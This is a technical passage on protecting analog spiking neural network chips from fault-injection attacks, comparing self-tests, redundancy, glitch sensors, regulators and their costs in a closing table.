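- The online test runs during normal use. A counter records the neuron's output spikes and returns to zero whenever an input spike arrives. A healthy neuron needs several inputs for each output, so its counter stays low. Eight output spikes without an input overflow the 3-bit counter and raise an alarm.

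The chip then turns the saturated neuron into a dead one, which the group calls "fault hopping". One extra transistor can cut the bias current of the neuron's comparator, which also saves the power the neuron would waste. Alternatively, the controller that routes spikes between layers can set the neuron's outgoing connections to zero. This needs less hardware because all neurons share the controller, but the faulty neuron keeps drawing power.

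How much it helps to disable a saturated neuron depends on the network. In the gesture network that Raptis and colleagues tested, far fewer neurons were critical when dead than when saturated, so disabling saturated ones is clearly worthwhile. In their speech network, nearly all neurons were critical either way, so disabling a saturated one would reduce the damage but rarely remove it.

Spyrou and colleagues used triple modular redundancy (TMR) for the output layer. Three identical neurons represent each class, and a small voting circuit passes on the output that at least two of them share. The output neurons make up only 0.57% of the digit network and 0.04% of the gesture network, so tripling them increases the total number of neurons by about 1.1% and 0.08%, respectively.

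Majority voting among three copies of a neuron works when only one copy fails. If an attacker lowers the supply voltage of all three, they shift in the same way and the vote passes on the wrong result. Placing the copies far apart, with separate supplies, would help against a laser or a local glitch, but not against a voltage change at the chip's power pin.

The online test would not detect an ordinary supply attack either. With an 18% lower threshold, the Axon Hillock neuron in the earlier example still needs 164 input pulses instead of 200, so it would not produce eight spikes without an input. But the test might limit the worst outcome in the Penn State-led network. If inhibitory neurons fired continuously because their thresholds had fallen below their reset voltage, the counters would overflow and switch them off. Losing inhibition should harm the network less than constant suppression,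 though nobody appears to have tried this.

Sorrentino and colleagues point out that the study's evaluation was behavioural and ran in software, so the total area, power and delay that the defences add remain unconfirmed. They did simulate the self-test and switch-off circuits for one analog neuron, in an older 0.35 µm process.

Another defence is to train the network with simulated faults. According to *ESupNNet* (2026), which concerns conventional networks, this can reduce accuracy when there are no faults, uses more energy and rules out using a pre-trained network directly. To protect against a supply attack, the training would have to include shifts across whole layers as well as isolated failures.

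A chip that keeps learning may be able to repair itself. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, a radiation study, suggests that learning on the chip could replace keeping three copies of the connection memory, which takes three times the storage, but warns that learning may also amplify or accumulate some faults. This risk is greater with an attacker, who can time a disturbance so that the network learns from it.

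### Glitch sensors and regulators from conventional chips

Designers of conventional chips have much better evidence that their sensors work. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a monitor fabricated in a 65 nm process and tested on 50 chips. It detected supply glitches as small as 120 mV that lasted 9 ns, about ten million times shorter than the dummy neuron's window.

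The monitor contains a chain of logic gates and adjusts their total delay to match the width of the clock pulse. A supply glitch changes the gates' delay but not the incoming clock, so the two no longer match. If the difference exceeds a chosen limit, the monitor raises an alarm within the same clock cycle. A tighter limit catches smaller glitches but produces more false alarms on a noisy supply.

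Each monitor takes up 1,500 µm², roughly one and a half times the area estimated earlier for an Axon Hillock neuron. Ten monitors, the number on each test chip, would take up an acceptable area even in a small network. Their power use is harder to accept, because one monitor uses 0.487 mW on average at 1.2 V with a 250 MHz clock. A driver that supplies 200 nA from 1 V uses 0.2 µW, so one monitor would use as much power as the input drivers of about 2,400 neurons.

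*A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection* (Ray, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector that uses about a ninth of that power. This would still equal the power drawn by the input currents of 270 neurons, but one or two such detectors would add little to the power use of a chip with tens of thousands of neurons.

Sensors for digital chips look for events that cause digital errors, so they may miss slow changes. The monitor from He and colleagues keeps adjusting itself, so it did not respond to a temperature change of 2 °C per minute but detected heating at 1,200 °C per minute. It might also adjust to a slow drop in supply voltage. Such a drop could be harmless on a digital chip as long as the gates still finish in time, but it would shift an analog neuron's threshold.

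Thales' *Voltage Glitch Detector*, a commercial analog circuit, has a similar limit. According to the company's specification, it uses less than 2 µA and responds to supply slopes between 100 million and 2 billion volts per second. A 0.2 V drop spread over 1 µs has a slope of only 0.2 million volts per second, 500 times below the detector's minimum. An analog SNN would therefore also need a detector that compares the supply level with a stable reference.

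Light sensors can detect lasers. He et al. cite three designs for encryption circuits with area overheads of 28%, 20% and 3%, the last in a much more advanced manufacturing process. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent area overhead for an analog neuron array.

An on-chip regulator can prevent much of the disturbance from reaching the neurons. In simulations, Vosoughi and Köse (2019) found that a regulator reduced the number of faults that voltage glitches caused in part of an encryption circuit. They also examined how the protection depends on the size of the regulator's capacitors and its number of phases, which are parallel stages that switch in turn. Vosoughi, Wang and Köse (2020) developed the idea further in *Voltage regulator assisted lightweight countermeasure against fault injection attacks* and stressed that the choice of regulator type and components matters.

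A voltage regulator suits an analog SNN because it stabilises the input pulses, thresholds, feedback steps and refractory periods together. Its main weakness is that it cannot compensate for a deep drop in the external supply. A low-voltage detector would cover that case by halting the chip before the regulator could no longer hold its output steady, but neither defence would stop a laser aimed at a neuron.

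All of these sensors can also fail or drift. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) aged a programmable chip for 535 hours at 85 °C with its supply 20% above normal. The reading of one delay-based sensor fell by 44%, and the frequency of another fell by 2.6%. More than three quarters of each change happened in the first 100 hours. In a separate test with 79 sensors across a chip, warming made some faster and others slower, so a single temperature correction would not work for all of them.

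Recalibration can correct this drift, but an attacker could exploit it by shifting the supply in small steps until the sensor accepted the wrong voltage as normal. Cetin and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating only under trusted conditions and limiting how far each update can move the baseline.

An alarm also protects the chip only if the chip can respond in time. Cetin and colleagues describe attacks in which a rapid drop in supply voltage stopped the clock before a digital chip could erase its secrets. An SNN in use could instead discard the current answer and repeat the calculation. During training, it would also have to stop learning and restore an earlier copy of its connection weights, because STDP may already have changed them in response to the fault. With a 100 ms detection window, that copy would have to date from before the window began.

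### Attacks, defences and costs compared

The evidence in the table comes from different circuits and networks, and the percentages have different baselines, so they cannot simply be added.

| Attack | Defence | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker or stronger input pulses | Op-amp current driver | Circuit design, with no published figure for the remaining variation | 3% more driver power, plus a stable reference |
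| Shifted threshold in the voltage-amplifier neuron | Bandgap reference | Output within ±0.56% from 0.85 to 1 V; no test at 0.8 or 1.2 V | 65% more area for 200 neurons, about 1.3% for 10,000 |
| Shifted threshold in the Axon Hillock neuron | Comparator with a bandgap reference | Circuit design, with no accuracy figure | 11% more power, plus the reference |
| Shifted threshold in the Axon Hillock neuron | Larger pull-up transistor | Simulated shift of 5.23% and accuracy loss of 3.49%, in conflict with the textbook equation | 25% more power |
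| Long, local change in supply | Dummy neuron in each layer | Simulated count changes by at least 10% over 100 ms | About 1% more area and power |
| Small changes to inputs or threshold range | Different learning settings or 150 neurons per layer | Simulated gain below one percentage point, without repeated runs | Retraining, and 50% more neurons in one case |
| Single dead or saturated neurons | Dropout, self-tests, fault hopping and tripled output neurons | Software tests on two networks by Spyrou and colleagues, and simulation of one neuron circuit | A few logic circuits per neuron, and 0.08 to 1.1% more neurons |
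| Fast supply glitches | Digital timing monitor | Measurements on 50 chips by He and colleagues, none of them SNNs | 1,500 µm² and 0.487 mW per monitor |
| Supply glitches and moderate increases | On-chip regulator | Simulated encryption circuits | No published figure for an SNN |
| Deep or slow drop in the whole supply | Low-voltage detector with a stable reference | No published test on an analog SNN | No published figure for an SNN |
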